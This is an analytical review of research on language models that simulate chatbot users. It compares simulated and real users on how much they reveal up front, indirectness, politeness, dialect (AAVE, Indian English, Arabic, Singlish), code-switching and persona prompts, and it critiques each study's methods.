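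For tasks on which the real user took at most six turns, people's first messages expressed 56% of the sub-goals on average. First messages from the two prompted simulators in this comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expressed between 70% and 77%, even though their prompt told them to split information across turns and not to give everything at the start. The prompt also told them not to overdo this.

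People also used far fewer words for each thing they wanted:

| Speaker | Words per sub-goal | Mentions of a sub-goal that repeat an earlier one | Messages that only repeat | Messages with no sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 34 | 38.8% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77 | 52.4% | 47.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83 | 52.4% | 45.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 | 51.0% | 47.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99 | 41.8% | 35.8% | 14.5% |
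| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 127 | 64.9% | 57.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 190 | 53.1% | 43.2% | 24.2% |

The first column shows the median, over conversations, of the user's total words divided by the number of different sub-goals they expressed. Repeating a request raises this number because it adds words without adding a sub-goal.

Some of the repetition probably comes from simulators continuing conversations for too long. Qwen3.5-9B ended 91% of its conversations itself and repeated itself least, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 22%, continued the rest to the turn limit, and repeated itself most. A simulator that reveals three quarters of its intention in its first message soon runs out of new things to say. But people also repeat themselves, in a third of their messages, so a realistic simulator should sometimes do so too. The assistants may also matter, because a user may repeat a request that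 the assistant missed, and the simulators all had Qwen3.5-9B as their assistant while the real users did not.

### Where the sub-goals come from

To get the sub-goals, Gul and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra read all of a user's messages and write a numbered list of the user's goals. The model then rewrote the list in more general terms, so that a simulator working from the summary had a fair chance of covering each item.

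Like any summary of a finished conversation, such a list can include goals that the user formed only partway through. One of the worked examples in the extraction prompt probably includes some. A user asks whether quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism, then what "Hawkins" said, and later whether any of this has philosophical implications. The resulting list has three goals, and the first message expresses only one of them. The user may have been withholding the other two questions, but it seems more likely that the user thought of them during the conversation.

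If much of the gap exists because people think of some of what they want only during the conversation, it should shrink when they know everything they want beforehand. The paid customers in τ-bench knew this because they had it in writing. The best simulator overall came fairly close to the human–human ceiling on information pattern with these customers, but much less close on style. This fits the explanation only loosely, because the information-pattern score combines the share of words in the first two messages with several other counts.

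The choice of conversations also makes people look more gradual than they are. Gul and colleagues kept only multi-turn conversations, which leaves out anyone who asked for everything at once, got it and left. In the original WildChat release, about 59% of conversations have a single turn. If we assumed that those people disclosed everything in their first message, and counted the rest at 56%, the average for real people would be about 82%, which is higher than either simulator's. That comparison would be unfair too, because the simulators never attempted the single-message tasks, and the test set deliberately contains about as many tasks with six sub-goals as with two. Still, the 56% describes only people whose conversations continued, so it is weak evidence of how chatbot users in general begin.

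Marking errors seem to be a smaller problem. The list of sub-goals came from the real users' messages, so those messages should cover all of them, and GPT-5.6-Luna found 96%. Missing 4% can't produce a gap of 14 to 21 points. But GPT-5.6-Luna was also one of the simulators, and it may recognise goals more easily in prose like its own.

Some evidence also suggests that the summaries alone don't explain the front-loading. Models trained to write users' messages received the same summaries but did not front-load in the same way. Two of them had expressed only 68% and 80% of the sub-goals by the end, so they revealed less at the start partly because they left some sub-goals out entirely. But UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues rewarded for both completeness and naturalness, reached 90% by the end and still revealed less at the start than the prompted simulators did. Evidently, a simulator can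 be given the whole intent in advance without revealing it all at the start. I would therefore treat front-loading as a real tendency of prompted simulators, but the distance from 56% as a poor estimate of its strength.

### Announcing the next step

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, made a different kind of comparison, using a cooking game in which the assistant can see what the user is doing. Forty-five people steered a cook around a virtual kitchen with the keyboard and typed messages to the assistant. Language models that can also process images simulated users in the same game. A program then sorted both groups' messages by looking for typical words and phrases.

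| Kind of message | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the user's own next action | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Asks where something is or what to do next | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Corrects the assistant | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Greets the assistant | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Asks about strategy or planning | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Asks for a reminder or alert later | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Other | 26.0% | 42.1% |

Simulated users announced their next action in nearly a quarter of their messages, though a person has little reason to do so when the assistant will see the action happen. Announcements like "I'll chop the tomato now" make simulated users more explicit than real people, but not more direct in their requests, because they don't ask for anything.

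The human sample is very small, with 154 messages compared to 63,512 simulated ones, so the 1.3% is only two messages. Chance alone is still very unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3% and 23.8%, even if a few talkative players wrote many of the 154. The difference in corrections, however, could easily disappear in a larger sample.

Simulated users also talked far more than people did, which the percentages don't show. They wrote 11.7 messages per 100 steps of game time, compared with 0.39 for people, though the messages were similar in length, at 7.4 and 5.9 words. So although questions about what to do next made up a smaller share of the simulated users' messages, simulated users still asked far more of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their software may be responsible, because it keeps prompting the simulated user to consider speaking. People also needed the keyboard to cook,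 so typing messages took time away from cooking. Simulated users might announce their plans less often if they had the same constraint.

### Do models hint as often as people?

Neither of these studies counted hints. Gul and colleagues recorded whether a message expressed a sub-goal, not whether it did so by a command, a question or a hint. Their results are about gradual disclosure, or underspecification when people never supply a detail. A test of indirectness itself would give people and models the same goals in the same situations and count how often each group used each level of Blum-Kulka's scale.

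Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used a similar design, but studied feedback rather than requests. In their scenarios, someone who has just given a performance or presentation asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's true opinion ranges from zero to three hearts, and the speaker may want to be informative, kind, or both. They collected 1,248 free responses from 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Two other language models labelled the politeness strategies, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

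Hints were fairly rare among both people and models. When their opinion was favorable, people used less hedging and conventional indirectness, but models kept using both, so the models were more indirect in this setting. It is unclear how far this carries over to requests, because someone asking a chatbot for a cover letter mostly doesn't have feelings to protect, as someone giving bad feedback does.

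An earlier part of the same study suggests why a model might never hint. Zhao and Hawkins had models choose among eight fixed responses, such as "It wasn't terrible", and compared the results with people's choices in an experiment by Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, *Polite speech emerges from competing social goals* (2020). People's choices were spread over several responses, while a model usually gave the same answer, even when the prompt varied the speaker's gender, job and city. If one person in ten hints and a model always chooses the most common form, the model will never hint. A model that predicts well what people usually say could therefore be useless for interpreting the people who hint.

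Other researchers have asked models to produce indirect requests. In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 453 requests for testing the small models inside virtual assistants. Each request had to convey a particular choice, such as an inexpensive restaurant, without naming it. Crowdworkers judged which choice each request implied and how likely a six-year-old would be to work it out.

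This shows that models can write indirect requests when told to, but not how often they would do so unprompted. There are no human requests to compare with, because the crowdworkers only rated requests. Paying them to write their own would have cost more. Mannekote and colleagues also used "indirect" loosely. "I'm looking for something with a budget-friendly menu in town" replaces "inexpensive" with a longer phrase, but it is still an open request for a restaurant. They also required each request to point to exactly one choice. That makes sense for a test with correct answers, but many real hints are ambiguous, and people sometimes hint so that they can deny having asked.

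The discourse completion task is a more suitable tool. Participants read a description of a situation and write what they would say in it. Linguists have long used the task to compare requests across languages, and some now give it to models. Lee and Cook (2024), in *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, gave ChatGPT 144 such tasks, including requests and apologies, to see whether it could help language learners. A model used for teaching only needs to give answers that suit the situation, while a simulator also has to give each kind of answer about as often as people do.

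Shuai Li, a specialist in Chinese at Georgia State University, compared ChatGPT's requests in Chinese with those of native speakers and found that ChatGPT varied its requests less from one situation to another. This is relevant to directness because a person might hint to a boss but give a close friend an order. Tantucci and Sparvoli reached a compatible conclusion about ChatGPT's conversation more generally, finding it very good at conventional expressions but weak at the things people say only in one particular exchange. If that holds for requests, a model should handle "could you" well and be worse at hints, which rely on the particular situation. Confirming this prediction would require a count of hints.

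A shortage of hints would matter in practice. *Lost in the Request* tested email assistants, and indirect phrasing was the only style change that lowered performance with every model and system in its main comparison.

The indirect versions in *Lost in the Request* (2026) often dropped the verb that named the action, so the assistant had to infer what to do.

### Does more polite mean more indirect?

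Simulators are more polite than people, but that gives little reason to think they are also more indirect. Greater indirectness would be odd, given how explicit simulators are about everything else. Brown and Levinson treat indirectness as a way of being polite, but there are many other ways. "Please book a quiet table for four at seven on Friday" is polite, direct and complete. The polite words that Zhou and colleagues counted in τ-bench, such as "please" and "sorry", fit into direct requests as easily as indirect ones.

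Politeness and indirectness can also change in opposite directions in real prompts. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English messages from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers corrected them. Among messages that asked for something, the share with a polite or sociable marker fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025, while the share of indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7%.

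But the rise depends on a broad definition of indirectness. Šekrst and Karlić count fragments such as "translate song" as indirect, along with text pasted in with no instruction. Many people would call these underspecified or just brief. Without them, the indirect share hardly changes, going from 26.1% to 25.0%. Most of the rest are statements such as "I need this song translated", which Blum-Kulka's scale would treat as direct because they openly say what the speaker wants.

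Questions such as "Can you translate this song?" are conventionally indirect under any definition, and they declined along with politeness, from 8.5% of requests to 5.2%. Politeness and this one kind of indirectness may therefore be linked, but two yearly totals can't establish that, because they don't show whether the polite messages were also the indirect ones. ChatGPT's users in 2025 were also a different and much larger group than in 2023, and people may be more likely to share entertaining or successful conversations.

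A simulator's politeness is therefore some reason to expect that it will write "could you" more often than a person, but not that it will hint more. Where a person writes "table friday", a simulator could easily write, "Hello, could you please book a quiet table for four at seven on Friday?" The simulator's message is more polite, more indirect in form and far more complete.

How explicit real people are also depends on who they are. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample of prompts associated with a Reddit forum where ChatGPT users exchange prompting advice. A simulator that spells everything out may be a poor imitation of the general public but a better one of people who have studied how to write prompts.

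## Do simulated speakers stand in equally well for every dialect, country and age group?

A simulator that matches customers in general may still poorly match some groups, such as older people or speakers of a particular dialect. The most direct test so far is *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026). They had people from four countries play customers in τ-bench's retail tasks, and compared the agent's success with each group to its success with a simulated customer. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer.

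The participants formed nine groups. Six were from the United States, with three age groups of White speakers of Standard American English and three of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE has its own grammar, in which "He be doing too much" means that he does too much all the time. India, Kenya and Nigeria each contributed one group aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, but only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over took part.

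Each person played the customer in four tasks drawn from a set of 18. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and hints of personality from the instructions and asked people to converse as they normally would. But the researchers scripted the opening line, a greeting with an email address, so the study can't show how groups' first messages differ.

The simulator received no instructions about dialect, country or age, so one generic simulated customer stands in for every group. The study tests how well the agent's results with this customer predict its results with each group. It does not test whether GPT-4o can write AAVE or Indian English.

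### How the error works

To get tasks of varying difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran the benchmark five times with simulated customers. They picked three tasks on which the agent never succeeded, three on which it succeeded once, and so on up to three on which it always succeeded. They then calculated the outcome calibration error as Zhou and colleagues did, but over these six levels and in percentage points:

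Error = Σᵢ wᵢ · |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

Here Hᵢ and Sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator at level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level, about one sixth.

For the American participants as a whole, the error was 15.1 points. This is the average size of the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, across six levels of success with the simulator. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On the tasks where it succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. These two levels account for 8.6 of the 15.1 points. The average success rates are closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out.

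### Which groups the simulator forecast worst

| Group | Agent's success rate | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – 35 to 54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
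| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent did clearly worse with AAVE speakers, and the difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 8 points in the youngest age group, 12 in the middle one and 19 in the oldest. It is less certain that the gap widens with age than that it exists. Seshadri and colleagues analysed each age group separately, with only about 88 conversations in the oldest AAVE group, and their estimates for the two older groups are too imprecise to show that the gap grows between them.

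The higher error for AAVE speakers largely follows from their lower success rate. The agent's average success rate with the simulator is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent averages 39.4% with a group of real speakers, the error for that group must be at least 10.6 points, regardless of how the gaps are distributed across the six levels. For speakers of Standard American English, the minimum is 0.6 points. So the two columns of the table aren't independent evidence that simulators stand in poorly for AAVE speakers.

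The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Seshadri and colleagues single out Indian English, along with AAVE, as the variety the simulator represents worst, but this result is weak. A group of 40 people held only about 27 conversations at each level, so its success rate there can easily be 10 points off by chance, and the formula counts every such deviation as error, in either direction. India's 18.9 and Nigeria's 17.6 are practically equal.

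### Too hard and too easy

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Part of this pattern probably comes from how they sorted the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs to set a task's difficulty level and to calculate the simulated success rate that they compared with the human one. If the agent failed all five runs through bad luck, the task counted as a 0% task, even though the agent would sometimes succeed when human participants tried it again. The opposite happened with tasks where the agent succeeded five times through good luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones.

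A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. Suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks that failed all five times would then have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks that succeeded all five times would average 86%. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, the measured error would be 8.6 points, compared with the 11.7 points found for speakers of Standard American English. Other plausible assumptions about the tasks would change the 8.6 figure but would not reduce it to zero.

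A follow-up experiment in *Lost in Simulation* fits this explanation. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and ran it five more times, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. If the true rates are spread evenly, five more runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks, though the researchers took the change as a sign that the prompt matters.

Regression to the mean can't explain everything, though. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded with the GPT-4o simulator 68% of the time, so regression should make tasks at the 60% level do slightly better on another try, not drop to 39%. Only three tasks were at that level, so a single unusual one might be responsible. Regression also can't explain the gap between AAVE and Standard American English, because every group was compared with the same simulated figures. Rerunning the simulator on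 the 18 chosen tasks would have removed the regression problem.

### Did dialect cause the failures?

Speakers of AAVE and Standard American English wrote very similar messages by the study's counts. They averaged 12.4 and 12.6 words per turn, respectively, used a polite expression in 19.7% and 19.1% of turns, and asked a question in 10.0% and 11.6%. Differences this small are unlikely to explain an 11-point gap in success.

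The clearest difference was in how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, for instance exchanging an item for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English, and 32.2% of simulated conversations. Such errors can occur because the agent misread the customer or because the customer gave the wrong information.

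Seshadri and colleagues tried to separate these causes by reading 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. In the human conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 11 failures and the customer alone for 28; in the simulated ones, the counts were 22 and 18. A developer who tests only on simulated customers would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with vague or mistaken customers. But the researchers don't break down the 45 human conversations by dialect, and some of the customers' failures may have happened because paid participants overlooked part of their instructions.

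Nobody checked whether the AAVE speakers used AAVE with the agent, either. They had chosen "mostly" AAVE in a question about their everyday English, but people may talk to a machine differently than to their friends. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024) asked speakers to imagine talking to a voice assistant, a stranger and someone close to them. They spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less with the assistant. That study was about speech, and typing may be different, but the similar message counts could be explained by many participants switching to more standard English. The American groups also differed in race because of how the researchers recruited them, so dialect wasn't the only difference between them. The agent study does show that the agent served one group worse and that a test with the usual simulator would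 not have revealed this.

The choice of simulator matters nearly as much as the choice of human group. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though Seshadri and colleagues note that the newer model may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training. Small changes to the prompt lowered the error for some groups and raised it for others. Limiting politeness lowered it by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city lowered it by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Each change required five new runs and a new sorting of the tasks, so some of these shifts are probably noise.

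### How groups differ in what they type

The same conversations show roughly how much groups differ when everyone has the same task. Age affected style more than dialect did. Among speakers of Standard American English, those aged 55 and over wrote 14.8 words per turn and were polite in 22.1% of turns, compared with 11.4 words and 15.6% for the youngest group. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of turns, while the average for all participants was 9.8%.

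The simulator used polite expressions in 39.2% of its turns, compared with at most 24.0% for any human group. It also asked questions in 18.8% of its turns, nearly twice the human average. A generic simulator with these habits misrepresents every group, including speakers of Standard American English, and the human groups are mostly closer to one another than to the simulator.

When people choose their own tasks, groups can also differ in what they want. Adding up over intents,

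P(u | p) = Σ_g P(g | p) · P(u | g, p)

so the messages of two groups can differ because the groups have different intents, because they word the same intent differently, or both. A study with assigned tasks removes the first cause. A collection of people's own prompts mixes the two.

For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts by asking for the last ten requests each had made to a chatbot. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and the researchers grouped the steps into lower, middle and upper class.

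| Social class (self-rated) | Words per prompt | Concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 | Prompts with a greeting, thanks or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27.0 | 2.66 | 6.3% |
| Middle | 22.3 | 2.63 | 5.1% |
| Upper | 18.4 | 2.57 | 4.3% |

In *The AI Gap*, lower-class participants wrote prompts almost 50% longer than those of upper-class participants, a statistically significant difference. Upper-class participants also used slightly more abstract words. The paper's abstract lists greetings and thanks as another class difference, but that trend isn't statistically significant in the detailed analysis.

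Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class people need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity. The groups also often wanted different things, which could easily affect prompt length. When the topic was money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants asked when to buy a house or how long to invest. Lower-class participants used chatbots more for brainstorming and general conversation, and upper-class participants used them more for editing and coding. Nobody has compared the classes on the same task. The participants also selected the prompts themselves and may have invented some.

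If lower-class users write more because they bring different problems, a simulator needs a different set of tasks to represent them, whereas if they use more words for the same problem, it needs a different way of speaking. The groups overlap a great deal. A simple classifier that guessed a writer's class from the words in the prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class.

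### Can a model write AAVE as its speakers do?

Having the simulator speak each group's dialect helps only if the model uses the dialect's features about as often as its speakers do, and in the same contexts.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted seven features of AAVE grammar in text by people and by three small models. One comparison used tweets from 2013 by people whose vocabulary suggested AAVE. The models received an explicit request for tweets in AAVE. Five of the features were common enough for a useful comparison:

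| Uses per 10,000 sentences | People | Gemma 2 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ain't" | 242 | 202 | 116 | 881 |
| Multiple negation ("I don't never have no problems") | 250 | 72 | 205 | 267 |
| Missing "is" or "are" ("Your mama a weight-lifter") | 255 | 98 | 255 | 254 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 44 | 36 | 88 | 4 |
| "done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet") | 14 | 13 | 3 | 66 |

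Each model distorted the dialect differently. Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and habitual "be" a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" half as often as people did and habitual "be" twice as often. A single score for how dialectal a text is could hide both errors. The models also tended to attach the features to the wrong subjects, and they often didn't use a feature at all with some of the words people most often used it with.

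Dunlap and McCoy's other comparison used interviews with 272 AAVE speakers. The models underused most of the features, and GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't". But the prompt asked for an African American man or woman from a particular city, speaking naturally, and didn't mention AAVE, so an answer in fairly standard English is consistent with it. The human baseline also looks unreliable, since a check on samples from the same interviews gives a far higher rate of "ain't" than the main results do.

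The invented interviews were also stereotyped in content. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and repeatedly found the same themes: absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. GPT-4o-mini's interviews were much more cheerful in tone than the real ones. Stereotypes like these could affect what a simulated customer requests as well as the grammar.

Larger models have shown a different weakness. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B rewrite a chatbot's lines in African American English (another name for AAVE) at three strengths. At the highest strength, the models mainly respelled words to suggest pronunciation, and did so more than three times per turn. Twelve students who had grown up with the dialect judged the strongest versions less grammatical, less faithful to the original meaning and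 more offensive than the milder ones. The prompt specified a middle-aged woman, but the students noted that most of the models sounded like a young man.

The students also preferred the chatbot in standard English on every measure. This is evidence of what they want from an assistant but not of how they would write to one, so assistants and simulated users need different tests even when the dialect is the same.

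*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar findings from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English. The models answered in standard English by default, and when the researchers asked them to imitate the writer's style, native speakers found the replies especially prone to stereotyping.

### Dialect by rule

Some researchers convert standard English into a dialect by rule rather than relying on the model's version of that dialect. The best-known converter, Multi-VALUE, takes its rules from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and how common each is in dozens of varieties of English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that Multi-VALUE's developers had speakers of Indian English, African American English and other varieties check whether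 the output was grammatical in their dialect. This check is useful, but hardly anyone may actually type a given grammatical sentence to a shop.

Native speakers in *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found such conversions exaggerated and often antiquated. One converter had an Irish person with an untidy linen closet write "Thou have any tips". The rules also covered only grammar, so they didn't change "linen closet" to "hot press", the Irish term. Oh and colleagues had native-speaker linguists rate every feature again, and the linguists' ratings of what users say agreed with eWAVE's only 34% of the time.

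Oh and colleagues' own system adds spelling and vocabulary, and has a language model apply the grammar rules one at a time. They needed this procedure because even strong models drifted back to standard grammar when told not to. Native speakers of six varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English, preferred the results to the earlier converter's about 99% of the time. That is a large improvement on a poor alternative, but it doesn't show that the system uses each feature as often as real speakers do, which a speaker model needs to get right. The system turns the linguists' ratings into probabilities by a rule of thumb that gives any feature that is neither pervasive nor extremely rare a 60% chance of being selected for a conversation.

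Using the rules more often doesn't solve this. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes a pipeline whose synthetic text was less dialectal than real text even when it applied every rule at every opportunity, because the rules covered too few of the dialect's markers. So a converter can overuse the few features it has and still miss most of what makes a text sound local.

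Rewarding a model for dialect features has a similar drawback. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on real text from 18 varieties of English, then adapted them to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. One stage rewarded the models for dialect features detected by a classifier. Training for a particular variety made the output more recognisable to both human and automatic judges. But the training method that optimised most strongly for the reward produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three models. The reward adds up the classifier's probabilities for dozens of features, so perhaps many faint traces can score as high as a few unmistakable features.

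### Outside English

Ivey and colleagues found that simulators predicted WildChat users' next messages about as well in Chinese and Russian as in English, but they didn't look at dialects within those languages. Arabic is a harder test because its formal written language, Modern Standard Arabic, differs considerably from what people speak at home. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) had 16 models translate English into 16 Arabic dialects. Naming the dialect in the prompt helped a lot, but several models still often produced Modern Standard Arabic. GPT-4.1-mini and the Arabic model Jais-2-70B did best.

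Translation differs from simulation because a translator already has the content. But Oh and colleagues found the same fallback to a standard variety in English, and an Arabic simulator would probably show it too.

Automatic scores can exaggerate how poorly models write in dialect. Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling, so a good translation may match few of the words in a reference text. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a language-identification program gave models an accuracy of zero for Gulf dialects because its labels didn't match the study's dialect categories. It did so even when the text was clearly colloquial and plausible for the region.

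Informal varieties also change quickly. Foo and Li (2026), in *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language*, compared models' imitations of Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, with ten years of real informal messages. Models that sounded authentic also tended to sound like a particular period. For the same reason, the AAVE tweets from 2013 may not be a good standard for how people type to a chatbot now.

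Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. According to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), native speakers find model-written mixtures more natural when the other language supplies the grammar and English supplies some of the words, but models perform tasks better when English supplies the grammar. A developer who picks the mixed messages the assistant handles best will therefore end up with the less natural ones.

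Models seem to recognise natural code-switching better than these problems with writing it would suggest. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected up to 1,000 real mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and made a slightly altered version of each sentence. Bilingual people preferred the real sentences, and larger models more consistently gave those sentences the higher probability. This is encouraging for systems that score a person's words instead of generating them. However, a model can rank a real mixed sentence above a clumsy one and still give both a far lower probability than the same request entirely in English.

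## Does describing a person in the prompt make the model speak like that person?

A developer who wants a simulator to represent someone in particular usually adds a persona prompt, such as "You are a 74-year-old retired teacher." Write P for how people speak, Q for how the simulator speaks and d for the description. The prompt replaces Q(u | g) with Q(u | g, d), and it helps only if this brings the simulator closer to the person it describes:

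Gain = distance[Q(u | g), P(u | g, p)] − distance[Q(u | g, d), P(u | g, p)]

If a description fits many people, the model's messages should be compared with the average for those people. Adding the description can make the messages less accurate, so a change in the messages doesn't show that the description helped.

Telling the simulator that the dentist's patient is 74 can go wrong in several ways. The simulator may write the same tidy request as before. It may write like a stereotypical 74-year-old and apologise for being hopeless with computers. Or it may add something that the prompt never mentioned, such as a hip operation to schedule around.

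### Adjectives and measured habits

For *Back in Style* (2026), Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues wrote two descriptions of each of eight customers, including an Anxious Inquirer, a Busy Multitasker and a Technophobe. One used the usual adjectives, motives and sample phrases. The other specified how often, from "none" to "high", the customer should hedge, ask questions, use filler words and so on, and added rules against sounding like an assistant. Ten models then played the customers.

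A program compared the letter sequences in pairs of conversations. It computed how often two conversations by the same customer were more alike than two by different customers, where 50% is chance. With the adjectives, the average was near chance. With the specified rates, most models' customers became moderately distinguishable, but the change made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

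The comparison probably makes the customers look somewhat more alike than they were, because each customer seems to have gone through each scenario once, so only conversations by different customers could share a topic. This affects both versions equally, so the improvement is still real. However, it is an improvement in following instructions. The experiment included no real anxious customers, so it couldn't test whether the messages resembled theirs, and Konnelly and colleagues warn that the more faithful messages didn't necessarily sound natural.

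### Profiles of real users

The rates in *Back in Style* came from a sociolinguist's judgment. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead drew on real users' conversations in WildChat. GPT-4o read each user's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the user's own messages. It also added details such as age and education that it found or guessed. This produced 7,275 profiles.

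To test them, Zhu and colleagues picked 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o play the user in each, with and without that user's profile. GPT-4o also judged whether the real and simulated users matched in five respects:

| Respect | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Demeanour and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Wording, spelling and formality | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Knowledge of the subject | 93.3% | 93.2% |
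| Giving and asking for information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing and order of topics | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The average makes the starting point look better than it was because it includes knowledge, which had almost no room to improve. Excluding knowledge, adding a profile raises the match rate from 6.9% to 33.3%. In one example, a real student who wrote "u" for "you" asked a chatbot for three more things the government does. Without a profile, the simulated student opened with "Hi there!" and a full explanation. With a profile, the simulated student wrote "can u tell me 3 things" but also asked for "easy words pls", which the real student had not done.

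These figures measure how well a profile helps to reproduce a conversation, rather than how well it predicts a new one. Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the test conversation but kept the commands, and in 530 of the 600 cases GPT-4o had read the test conversation before writing those commands. The profiles also draw on the later part of WildChat, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and a scrambled internet address may cover several people. It would help to know how often GPT-4o judges two real conversations by the same person to match, because 33% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

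### One instruction, several performances

τ-bench's own instructions often include a personality or mood. When one said "You are extremely distraught," Llama 3 70B wrote "\*sobbing\*" and "\*choking back tears\*", while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test for mental-health chatbots, describes early simulated users who likewise put their states of mind between asterisks, and who thanked the chatbot profusely.

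To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had a language model remove these directives from the tasks and ran the benchmark again, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Simulator | Frustration words, with → without directives | Agent's success on retail tasks, with → without directives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% → 0.9% | 60.5% → 77.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.7% → 2.1% | 49.1% → 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.2% → 2.0% | 53.5% → 63.2% |

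The same words produce different behaviour in different models, but the exaggeration may not be what makes the tasks harder. When the directives were removed, GPT-4o barely changed its tone, yet the agent's success with it rose by 16.7 points, the most of any simulator. GPT-5-mini changed its tone dramatically, but the agent's success with it rose by only 1.8 points. Removing the directives may also have removed some real difficulty, such as an order to keep insisting on a refund.

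Zhu and colleagues also conclude that directives make scores incomparable between simulators. But the agent's retail success varied by 26.3 points across all six simulators both with and without the directives, so scores evidently differ between simulators for other reasons too.

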